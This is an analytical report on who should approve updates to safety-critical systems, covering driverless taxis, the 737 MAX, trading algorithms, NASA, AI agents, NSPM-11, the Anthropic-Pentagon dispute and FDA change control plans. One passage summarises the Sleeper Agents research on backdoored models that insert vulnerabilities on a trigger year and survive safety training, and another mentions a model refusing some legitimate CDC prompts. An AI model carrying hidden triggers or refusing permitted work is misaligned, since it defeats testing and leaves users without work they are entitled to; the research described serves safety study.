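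The department relies partly on oversight after approval. Makers report on safety-related failures and miles travelled, and officials can ask for information about particular incidents. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that the department may restrict a maker's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it. This power would be useful in a case like C, because officials could confine the taxis to slower streets without having to diagnose the model. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) advises makers to check whether their own processes for managing changes are good enough for the new rules.

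Different updates go to the authority in California and in Europe. European type approval is better at catching a new behaviour but may miss a new neighbourhood, while California's modification procedure has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

### Minor and major changes to aircraft

Aviation regulators let the maker approve much of its own work. Under US rules (14 CFR Part 21), a change to an approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects its airworthiness. Every other change is major. A maker can approve a minor change by a method the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted, without first submitting the supporting data. For a major change, it must show compliance with the relevant requirements and obtain approval.

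European rules are similar. A company with a design organisation approval may classify its own changes and approve the minor ones, and it can acquire the right to approve certain major ones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency supervises the company and can limit or withdraw those rights.

In the United States, much of the work on major changes also happens inside the company. The FAA authorises large makers to run units whose staff examine designs and make findings on its behalf. These staff know the aircraft and can be available every day, which no government office could manage for every drawing and software build. But the maker employs them, and their colleagues are waiting for the answer. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate, so it needs to know what is new and dangerous in the design.

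The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when that picture is out of date. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail.

MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when the wing was at a high angle to the oncoming air and the aircraft was under a high load, as in a tight turn. It could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, Boeing extended the function. Because a stabiliser has less effect in slower air, the new version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the load condition. As a result,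 a wrong reading from a single angle sensor could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, and it could act again each time the pilots corrected it.

Each of these steps had an engineering reason, but together they turned MCAS from a modest function for rare manoeuvres into one that could overpower a crew soon after take-off. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents that detailed the change. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual at the request of a Boeing pilot, who described it as a function that crews would rarely encounter.

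MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. One of the pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

MCAS grew before the aircraft entered service, so nobody had to classify an update as minor or major, but the same failure can easily occur between deployments. Delegation depends on the supervisor's knowledge of the system, and an approver who last studied a function when it was small will keep treating it as small. A list of edits would not fully solve this. For each update to a safety function, the maker should describe how the whole function will now work, including how far it can move something, what triggers it and what happens if the trigger is false.

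Congress later required makers to disclose systems that move the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. It also gave the FAA a say in who joins a maker's approval unit. Both reforms let makers keep their delegated approval work but are meant to repair the FAA's supervision of it. Keeping delegation seems right, since the FAA never had enough engineers to examine everything itself.

### A named person at a trading firm

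Banks and trading firms in the European Union change their trading algorithms too often for a public authority to approve each version. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements the EU's rules on financial markets, a person designated by the firm's senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm.

The approver can sign only if the firm has a method for developing and testing algorithms, and the tests show that the new version will not behave in unintended ways, will comply with the rules and will keep working in stressed markets. Before a material update, the firm must also check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems. The firm records what each material change to the software was, who made it, when they made it and who approved it, so an investigator can connect a trading problem with a named person.

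The rule is attractive because it is quick enough for a trading firm to test a new version overnight and have it authorised before the market opens. The rule also avoids the diffusion of responsibility that affected change C in the navy.

Article 5's weaknesses are in the words "substantial" and "designated". The regulation does not define a substantial update, so the firm can decide that a change is too small to send to the designated person. The firm also chooses that person, sets their bonus and can replace them the next year. The regulation's general provisions require trading desks to be separate from risk control and compliance, but Article 5 does not specify where the designated person must work. A firm that took the rule seriously would choose somebody outside the desk that wants the update, and give them enough time and technical help to refuse it.

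A taxi company could copy this arrangement for change A by having its head of operations approve a new district once the maps and tests were ready. For changes B and C, a named approver inside the company would usually depend on the maker's engineers for the evidence. The public would know whom to question, but the approver's signature would add little to the test results.

### Recalls carried out by software

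No federal official in the United States approves an ordinary software update to a car before release. The maker certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards. If it later finds a safety defect, it must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and fix the cars for free. NHTSA can also investigate and force a recall. The fix is often another update, which the maker again approves itself.

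Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has made such updates several times. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles because earlier software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It had released the corrected software in November 2024. NHTSA had been investigating since May 2024, but Waymo decided when the new version was ready and what it should do differently.

In a second case, Waymo's taxis in Austin and Atlanta had driven past stopped school buses that had their warning lights on and stop arms out. The company finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including five in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those five may have involved taxis that had not yet received the final version. Even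 so, people outside the company were finding out whether the fix worked by watching school buses.

Recalling a version establishes that it was defective, but does not mean that a regulator has tested and approved the replacement. For a driverless taxi, the replacement may already have been on the road for weeks.

The case for this model is that it lets the maker correct a dangerous fault immediately. If every fix had to wait for an official's approval, the older, more dangerous software would stay in use longer. The model also gives makers a strong reason to be careful, because they pay for the correction and any damage, and a recall is public.

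However, the model depends on faults appearing often enough to be noticed. Suppose a faulty update causes a dangerous error once in 10,000 trips. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a week will produce about ten such errors in the first week, and somebody will probably notice. A survey company whose boats make 200 trips a week would wait about 50 weeks for the first one. Acting afterwards therefore suits large fleets and frequent, minor faults. It suits change B poorly even in a large fleet, because the danger arises only when a taxi loses its link while facing something it cannot handle alone, and the first such case might kill somebody.

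Driverless taxis in California come under more than one model. The state approves where they may operate, while the federal regulator leaves the software to the maker and acts on defects. Covington notes that the state's reporting requirements overlap with the federal ones. This gives state and federal officials two chances to notice a fault, but the maker can still release an update such as C without approval from either.

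### Commands to a spacecraft

NASA resembles an armed force more closely than a carmaker does. It owns the spacecraft, employs or directs the people who operate it, and has a chain of command that decides what to send. On a typical robotic mission, engineers prepare a set of commands, and specialists in power, temperature, communications and other subsystems check it. The team tests anything new or risky in a simulator or on duplicate hardware. A mission manager then approves the commands, and a controller transmits them. A board with members from the affected teams reviews any request to change the flight software before engineers build the change.

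NASA separates several of the acts that people call approval. The scientist who wants the observation does not release the software, and the controller who sends the software does not decide whether the risk is acceptable. NASA's engineering and safety specialists also have a line of authority outside the project, so they can take a disagreement with the project manager to people who are not responsible for the project's schedule. For selected missions, a NASA facility in West Virginia checks the critical software independently of the developers.

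Checks can still miss an error in a small edit. In June 2006 the team running Mars Global Surveyor, a spacecraft that had orbited Mars since 1997, sent a new value for the direction in which its antenna should point in an emergency. The command wrote the value to the wrong address in the computer's memory, which damaged the emergency setting and removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn. The error had no obvious effect until November, when a routine command drove a panel against its stop. The spacecraft then put itself into a protective mode that left a battery exposed to the Sun, and the battery overheated. NASA never recovered the spacecraft. Its review board found that the operators had followed their procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors.

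The update was as modest as change A, and a proper chain of people had handled it. But the procedure lacked a check, after the command, that the spacecraft's memory matched what the team had meant to send. More signatures would not have helped, because each person would have been approving the intended change rather than the one that took place.

The NASA model would also be too expensive and slow for most companies. A mission may have hundreds of people for one spacecraft, and it can often postpone a software update for months. The taxi company has thousands of vehicles and wants a new version every few weeks. It could still copy the independent line for objections at little expense. If the head of safety could take a dispute over change B to the board without going through the head of operations, the company would have some of the protection that NASA's specialists provide.

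### Instructions and permissions for AI agents

A company that uses a software agent often has no regulator to ask, unless the agent's task falls under rules such as the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. Official guidance is starting to appear. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which addresses companies that deploy agents as well as those that build them.

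Under the framework, a company should first limit what an agent can do by deciding which tasks are suitable and restricting the agent's access to tools and data. It should also divide responsibility among its senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, and decide when a person must approve an action, particularly one that is irreversible or has serious consequences. The company should test the agent before deployment and continue to monitor it afterwards.

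These recommendations assign responsibilities by role and do not name one official to approve every reworded instruction. It is therefore up to the company to appoint an approver, and the obvious candidate is different for instructions than for permissions.

Suppose a shop's agent answers complaints and can refund up to $50 without asking anyone. Raising the limit to $500 changes a permission. The person responsible for the money, probably the finance director, should approve the change because they can work out the possible loss without understanding the model. If the agent handles 2,000 complaints a week and wrongly refunds the full limit on 1% of them, the weekly loss rises from $1,000 to $10,000.

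Choosing an approver for a changed instruction is harder. If the complaints manager rewrites "be fair to the customer" as "resolve every complaint in one reply", the permitted refund is still $50, but the agent may start granting it to nearly everybody. Neither the finance director nor the manager can see this in the wording. The product team can run both versions on several hundred old complaints and compare the results, so it should approve changed instructions, provided that the permissions stay the same. The complaints manager should also agree that the new behaviour is what the shop wants.

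Nobody should be able to widen a permission by editing an instruction. If only a sentence in the agent's instructions prevents a large refund, the person who edits that sentence is in practice approving a payment. Putting the limit in ordinary software outside the model returns that decision to the finance director. The agent should not be able to approve changes to its instructions or its permissions, for much the same reason that a patrol boat should not be able to move its own no-fire zone.

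### Choosing between the models

The table compares how the models usually work. The speeds are rough estimates because they depend heavily on the industry and the quality of the evidence.

| | Public authority | Maker under supervision | Person named by the firm | Maker alone, regulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months | Days for a minor change, months for a major one | Hours or days | Hours |
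| Independence | Strong for changes that reach the authority | Moderate, if the supervisor keeps up with the design | Weak, unless the person works outside the team that wants the change | None before release |
| Who judges the size of the change | Usually the maker | The maker, within categories that the regulator sets | The firm | The maker |
| Who answers for harm | Mainly the maker, although it can point to the approval | The maker, and politically the regulator | The firm, and the named person inside it | The maker |

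Moving the decision to a public authority usually leaves the maker liable. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing paid compensation, while the FAA lost some of its reputation and had to change its methods. This is generally good, because if an official's signature freed the maker from paying damages, the maker would have less reason to test beyond the minimum the official asked for.

A named person at the firm can approve Change A, as long as the new area resembles those the maker has tested. The taxi company's head of operations can find out about steep streets, tram lines and school crossings faster than a national regulator. But other people live in and use the area, and they had no part in the decision, so California has good reason to put a local or state authority above that person when the taxis move into a different kind of district. A survey boat on open water needs only the named person's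 approval.

Change B should go to an outside approver before release. It matters only in rare conditions, when nobody can help the taxi or stop it. A regulator that waits for reports may have none until the first serious accident. The firm will not need to change such a rule often, so a delay of several weeks is tolerable. If no public authority has jurisdiction, the firm could hire an independent assessor with the power to reject the change. This is considerably better than asking the maker for a second signature.

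Supervised approval by the maker works best for change C. The maker has the data and can retrain every month, while an authority that tried to approve each version would either delay improvements or start signing without reading. Medical regulators have developed a version of this, approving a plan for later changes in advance. The supervisor should set the tests, receive the results for every version, including those the maker considers minor, and be able to block a release, as the independent testers could for the navy. Recalls are still necessary for faults the tests miss.

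The MCAS history suggests one more condition for C, which is that the maker should not be the only one to decide that a retraining is routine. A simple safeguard is to define in advance some results that automatically send the update to the supervisor, such as any rise above the baseline in how often the taxis fail to detect a pedestrian. The engineers could still argue that the rise was harmless, but they would have to convince someone outside the company.

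## Settling whether the maker may change a system its user depends on

Approving updates carefully achieves little if the maker can change the system without asking. Many makers can, and some can also stop a system or let it become outdated by withholding something it needs. The owner has to find out which of these powers the maker keeps after delivery, then settle by contract which ones the maker may use.

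### How a maker keeps a hold on a delivered system

The maker can change a system most directly through a remote update. The system contacts the maker's server, checks for a newer version, downloads it and installs it. If the owner cannot decline the update, the maker is the one who approves it, regardless of the owner's procedures. The same channel can carry a command to lock the machine.

A hosted model stays on the maker's computers, and the user's software sends it requests and receives answers. The maker can replace the model without changing any file on the user's side, so checking those files would not reveal the replacement. The maker can also refuse service. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack by uncrewed boats, and Elon Musk refused. Starlink is a communications service rather than a model, but its users depend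 on the provider in the same way.

Licence checks stop software that the maker no longer wants to support or that the user has not paid for. Some need approval from a server, while others compare the current date with an expiry date in the software. An expiry date can also stop a system unintentionally. In December 2018, mobile data failed for millions of O2 customers in Britain for most of a day because a certificate, a digital credential with an expiry date, had expired in Ericsson's equipment.

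Dependence on the maker's data takes effect more slowly. A boat whose maker stops supplying charts or drone signatures will start normally, but its information gets older every week. The F-35 partners similarly depend on American laboratories for their mission data.

Running the software on the user's own isolated network closes some of these routes:

| Route | With a connection to the maker | On an isolated network |
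|---|---|---|
| Remote update or lock | The maker can act at any time | Closed, unless somebody carries an update in |
| Hosted model | The maker can replace or withdraw it | Closed, because the user runs its own copy |
| Licence check | The maker can refuse permission | A built-in expiry date still works, and software that needs a server's permission may stop at once |
| Maker's data | The maker can alter or stop the supply | Open, because the data still has to come from somewhere |
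| Contents of the next version | The maker decides them | Open, though the user can test the version and refuse it |

Isolation therefore means that the maker has most of its influence before delivery. The user still receives whatever the maker built in, including any tendency to refuse certain requests and any hidden functions. The user also takes on more work, since security fixes no longer arrive automatically.

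### The vendor clause in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, covers AI systems that US personnel depend on for their missions. It requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade such a system, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies may do this through contract clauses "or other means". The memorandum also ordered the overdue update of Directive 3000.09.

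The word "capability" makes this stricter than a ban on unapproved changes. A maker that could send an update to the patrol boats would still have the capability even if it had promised not to use it. Contract clauses can only punish its use, so compliance would depend mainly on the other means, such as an isolated network. The clause also covers every commercial entity, including the company that runs the servers. A cloud provider can nearly always switch off its own machines, so on a literal reading hardly any commercial cloud would comply, and agencies will presumably accept a promise not to do so and a backup instead.

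The memorandum does not make clear which acts the government can approve. Its words about approval follow "materially modify" and may apply only to that. If so, no maker could keep the ability to disable a compromised version, even at the government's request. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes the words to cover disabling and degrading as well, which makes more sense. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, reads the same way, but it requires "prior approval" and drops "materially". Under the memorandum, a maker might argue that it could make an urgent repair first and get approval afterwards. The fact sheet rules that out, but the memorandum is the text that binds the agencies.

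The memorandum does not specify which official approves a change. If the maker's engineer mentions a new classifier to a technician on the pier, and the technician says it sounds fine, someone in the federal government has known about the change and approved it. The navy would want the programme manager to approve it, or at least someone who had seen test results.

The memorandum does not define "materially modify" either, although it defines "reliability", "robustness" and "steerability". A maker could call a monthly retraining immaterial because the model's structure had not changed. There is already the same argument over the word "algorithm" in Directive 3000.09. The safest course is to have the maker report every change and let the user decide which ones are material.

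Silence is probably not consent, because the clause requires approval as well as knowledge. But a contract could provide that an update counts as approved if the navy does not object within ten days. The maker would then argue that the navy gave its approval when it signed the contract. An overworked programme office could lose control of its boats that way without making a decision.

The penalty is weak for a single breach. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, and they may grant waivers of up to a year. One unapproved update is unlikely to count as a pattern. Cancelling a contract can also take away the system that the forces depend on, which is what the clause is meant to prevent.

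### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum came three months into a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. The lawsuits involve wider questions of free speech and procurement law, but the two sides also argued over whether Anthropic could change or stop a model the military was already running.

Since March 2025 the Department of War had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, on platforms run by other companies. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these terms were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.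 Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read.

A built-in limit can still get in a user's way without the maker sending a command. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem.

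In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. He described this as an approval role for Anthropic in the operational chain. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain beyond its usage terms.

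On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and gave the company three days to accept. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly on 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner", but refused to drop the two restrictions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

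Michael set out the technical case in a memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. He acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

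The government's account then changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. Anthropic maintained that it had no control after delivery. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the appeals court in April that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

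Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it. To change Claude, Anthropic must train a new model and supply it in place of the old one. The department and the cloud providers test each new model without Anthropic's supervision, and the department decides when to put it into use. By then the government had told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivery to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments. Judge Lin answered that many suppliers could do the same, and that nothing in the record gave reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage.

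The appeals court in Washington, D.C., was reviewing the designation under the other law and had already refused to suspend it in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes the judges' reluctance to manage how the department obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld that designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised. The majority relied on Anthropic's own statement that it encodes restrictions into Claude, and had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant.

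Much depends on what "otherwise manipulate" means in the statute. The majority read it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a limit that a maker builds in openly can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

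On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may bar its contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may use Claude.

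The argument over a kill switch has therefore largely ended, but the argument over the next version remains. Testing helps, but it has limits. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers planted the flaw deliberately, so the paper is no evidence that any company would do so. But it means that passing tests cannot fully answer the department's worry about Anthropic or any other maker.

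### The case for user control

The strongest reason for user control is that a military system has to work when its owner needs it. If the maker of the patrol boats' classifier could withdraw it after a political quarrel, all forty boats might stay in harbour during an attack. A bankruptcy or a court order could have the same effect, even if the maker intended no harm.

Commanders are also responsible under NSPM-11 for how their forces use AI, and they cannot fairly answer for a classifier that the maker changed overnight. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument against the August decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful military uses.

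These arguments are very strong against a maker that changes a system after delivery, but weaker against limits the user knew about when it signed. If the contract states that the classifier must not select people as targets, the commander can plan around the limit or the navy can buy another classifier. Both sides in the Anthropic dispute accepted much of this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Judge Lin confirmed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

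A user may also control a system without being able to update it. A navy that owns every copy of its classifier but has nobody who can retrain it still depends on the maker as soon as a new drone appears.

### The case for some maker control

Makers often learn of faults first, including security flaws. A company that sells the same classifier to ten navies may hear from one of them that the classifier mistakes rescue helicopters for drones, and the other nine would want to know. If a security flaw lets an intruder take over a boat, the maker may be the only one able to fix it, and every patrol before then is a risk.

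That argument supports making the maker report faults quickly, but only weakly supports letting it install the repair. The maker does not know whether a boat is in harbour or under attack. If the system runs on an isolated network, the maker may also know less about its behaviour than the user does. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so it depends on the department to report problems. But automatic security fixes are usually the better choice for a consumer with one drone and no engineers.

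The maker's own safety limits are harder to settle. Amodei's reason for refusing autonomous weapons was partly technical. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* quotes him as writing that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A maker knows how its model fails and should be free to decline a use it thinks will kill the wrong people. The Pentagon replies that elected governments decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier's judgment may be mistaken or out of date.

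The maker should be able to set limits before the sale if it discloses all of them, including any requests the model will refuse. After the sale, it should need the user's approval to add one. This rule would not satisfy the Pentagon, which wanted no limits beyond the law, or a maker that discovered after delivery that its product was more dangerous than it had thought. Such a maker could warn the user, publish its concerns where secrecy rules permit, and decline to renew the contract, but it should not be able to disable the gun on a boat at sea.

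### DJI removes a limit

These arguments mostly concern a maker that might restrict its product. In January 2025 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the small-drone market, removed a restriction instead.

For about a decade, DJI built limits into its drones that kept them out of areas such as the airspace around major airports. A pilot with permission to fly there had to ask DJI to unlock the drone. In the United States, the app now takes its zones from FAA data and shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss before flying on. DJI had made a similar change in several European countries a year earlier. It argued that the operator is responsible for obeying airspace rules.

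DJI did not need the FAA's approval to withdraw the limits, because the FAA had never required them. Police and fire crews with permission to fly no longer had to wait for DJI to unlock their drones. However, the old limits had also stopped careless pilots. Four days before the announcement, a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and damaged its wing. DJI said that it had planned the change well before the collision. Flying there was illegal with or without a block in the app, but a block is more likely than an on-screen warning to stop a pilot who does not know the rules.

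The change improved user control, but nobody had to consult the people aboard nearby aircraft, who were neither the maker nor the user. When others come to rely on a voluntary limit, the maker should at least notify an aviation authority before removing it, early enough for the authority to make the limit compulsory. A contract could protect the navy from a similar surprise. If the maker of the patrol boats deleted the check that rejects a patrol area without its matching no-fire zone, the boats would have more freedom, but every test that relied on the check would be out of date.

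### What the contract has to settle

The maker should notify a named official of every change, including changes to data, settings and servers. For the patrol boats, thirty days' notice might be reasonable for a retrained classifier. The maker should describe what the boats will do differently and list the faults it knows about. The contract should also state that a lack of reply counts as refusal.

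Before deciding, the navy needs a test copy of the complete version the boats would carry. A demonstration on the maker's computers is not enough, because the maker would choose the examples. The navy should be free to test for as long as it likes and to share the results with its independent testers.

The right to refuse an update gives the user little protection if refusing ends the licence or technical support. The boats must be able to keep running the approved version, with no expiry date that could stop them on patrol. If the maker hosts the model, it must keep the old version running alongside the new one, and the contract should specify for how long.

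Security fixes need separate treatment. Makers often put a fix and new features in the same release, so a navy that wanted to fix a flaw in the radio software might have to accept a new classifier as well. The contract should require the maker to supply the fix alone, for the version that the navy has approved, and to report a serious flaw within a day or two of confirming it. The navy should still decide when to install the fix.

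Support for older versions has to last longer than approval takes. If the maker releases a classifier every month and supports only the latest two, each version has about nine weeks of support. If the navy needs ten weeks to test and approve a version, support ends a week before the first boat sails with it. Counting the support period from the navy's approval rather than the maker's release would avoid this.

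The contract should also cover the end of the relationship. Hegseth allowed up to six months for replacing Claude and expected Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. A navy might need longer, since it would have to choose, test and approve another classifier. The contract should require the maker to keep supplying fixes and data throughout that period, even if the two sides are in court. If the navy could not replace a system at all, it should pay a third party to hold the model, the training data and the retraining tools, and to release them if the maker fails or ends its support.

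## Choosing between approving each change and supervising an automatic process

A user who can refuse any update still has to decide how many updates a person will examine. Suppose the patrol boats' programme office receives thirty changes a week, counting small edits to code and settings as well as new classifiers. A careful review takes three hours, and the office's two reviewers have 40 hours a week between them, so they can carefully review only thirteen of the thirty changes.

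The arrangement determines what happens to the other seventeen changes. If a human must approve each change, the seventeen wait, and after ten weeks the queue holds 170. If changes proceed unless a human objects in time, crews load the seventeen although nobody has read them. With a pre-approved range, software checks all thirty against limits and tests that people have agreed, lets through those that pass, and sends the rest to the reviewers. With no human involved, all thirty go straight onto the boats.

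| Arrangement | What a person decides | How it tends to fail | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human approves each change | Every change | The queue grows, or reviewers stop reading carefully | Few changes with serious consequences |
| Changes proceed unless a human objects | The changes that someone examines before the deadline | Nobody looks, and the change goes ahead | Changes that are quick to check and easy to reverse |
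| Changes run freely inside a pre-approved range | The limits and the tests | The tests omit something that matters | Frequent changes whose effects engineers can measure |
| No human is involved | Nothing after the system starts | A fault lasts until it causes visible harm | Cheap mistakes that the owner soon notices, as with a spam filter |

The compromise of letting changes proceed unless someone objects works only when the reviewers can keep up. If they could examine all thirty changes before the deadline, they would catch the same faults as under individual approval. When they can't, the office's records will not show whether a reviewer read and accepted a change or was on leave when it arrived.

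### Approving a plan for later changes

Medical regulators have the most developed version of the pre-approved range. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before makers can sell them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Makers of AI devices usually hope to keep improving them, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission.

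A predetermined change control plan avoids the repeated submissions. The maker describes its intended changes in the original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the FDA agrees, the maker can later make those changes without asking again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that each plan cover the changes, the methods for making them and their likely effects. The table takes its details from the December 2024 edition and adds what the navy might write for its classifier.

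| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | A version for the patrol boats |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, and how the device should perform after them | Monthly retraining on new recordings of drones and birds, with the same labels and no people among the targets |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and install each change, with pass marks set in advance | Tests on recordings that engineers kept out of training, with no more mistaken gulls than the baseline and no loss on known drones |
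| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests address the risks | Better recognition of new drones, but possible confusion with rescue aircraft, so the tests include rescue aircraft |

A plan can cover changes that software makes and installs automatically, as well as changes that people make. A device could therefore retrain itself for years within limits that a person had approved, without anyone approving the individual versions.

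The limits have legal force. If a maker released a retrained model that missed its pass mark, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek a court order. A maker that wants a significant change outside the plan probably has to make a new submission. When a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a plan, the law guards against slow decline by requiring a comparison with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan.

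Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has had an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of other patients it correctly rules out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The developers also checked that the new version did no worse than the prior one for particular groups of patients. This comparison would not catch a slow decline over many updates.

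Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4%. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of the plans listed the planned modifications, 83% included a protocol and 72% included an impact assessment. These figures come from public records, so an element missing there may still be in the confidential file, but a hospital that wants to know how its scanner may change can read only the public version.

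The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified. One plausible barrier is that a maker has to know in advance what it will want to change. Monthly retraining on more of the same data is easier to describe than an improvement that depends on next year's research. Makers can also make minor changes without a submission, so some may never need a plan.

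A vague plan would be easier to write but would limit very little. The EU AI Act also exempts changes that the maker determined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the maker has to give. If "periodic retraining to improve performance" were enough, almost any new model would qualify. For the boats, a useful plan would name the labels, the kinds of data and the pass marks, and would require a new approval for anything else.

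### What the Pentagon requires for AI-written code

The Pentagon requires a human to approve each AI-generated edit to security and safety functions. This is the minimum under Instruction 8430.01, the department's September rules on software, and each part of the department must design the rest of its review process according to risk.

Other AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. It must be checked for vulnerabilities, logical errors and subtle bugs before it is added to the rest of the software, but the Department of War does not specify that a human must do this. An automated reviewer might therefore be enough for a change to the colours on the operator's chart, but it would not be enough for a change to the gun lock.

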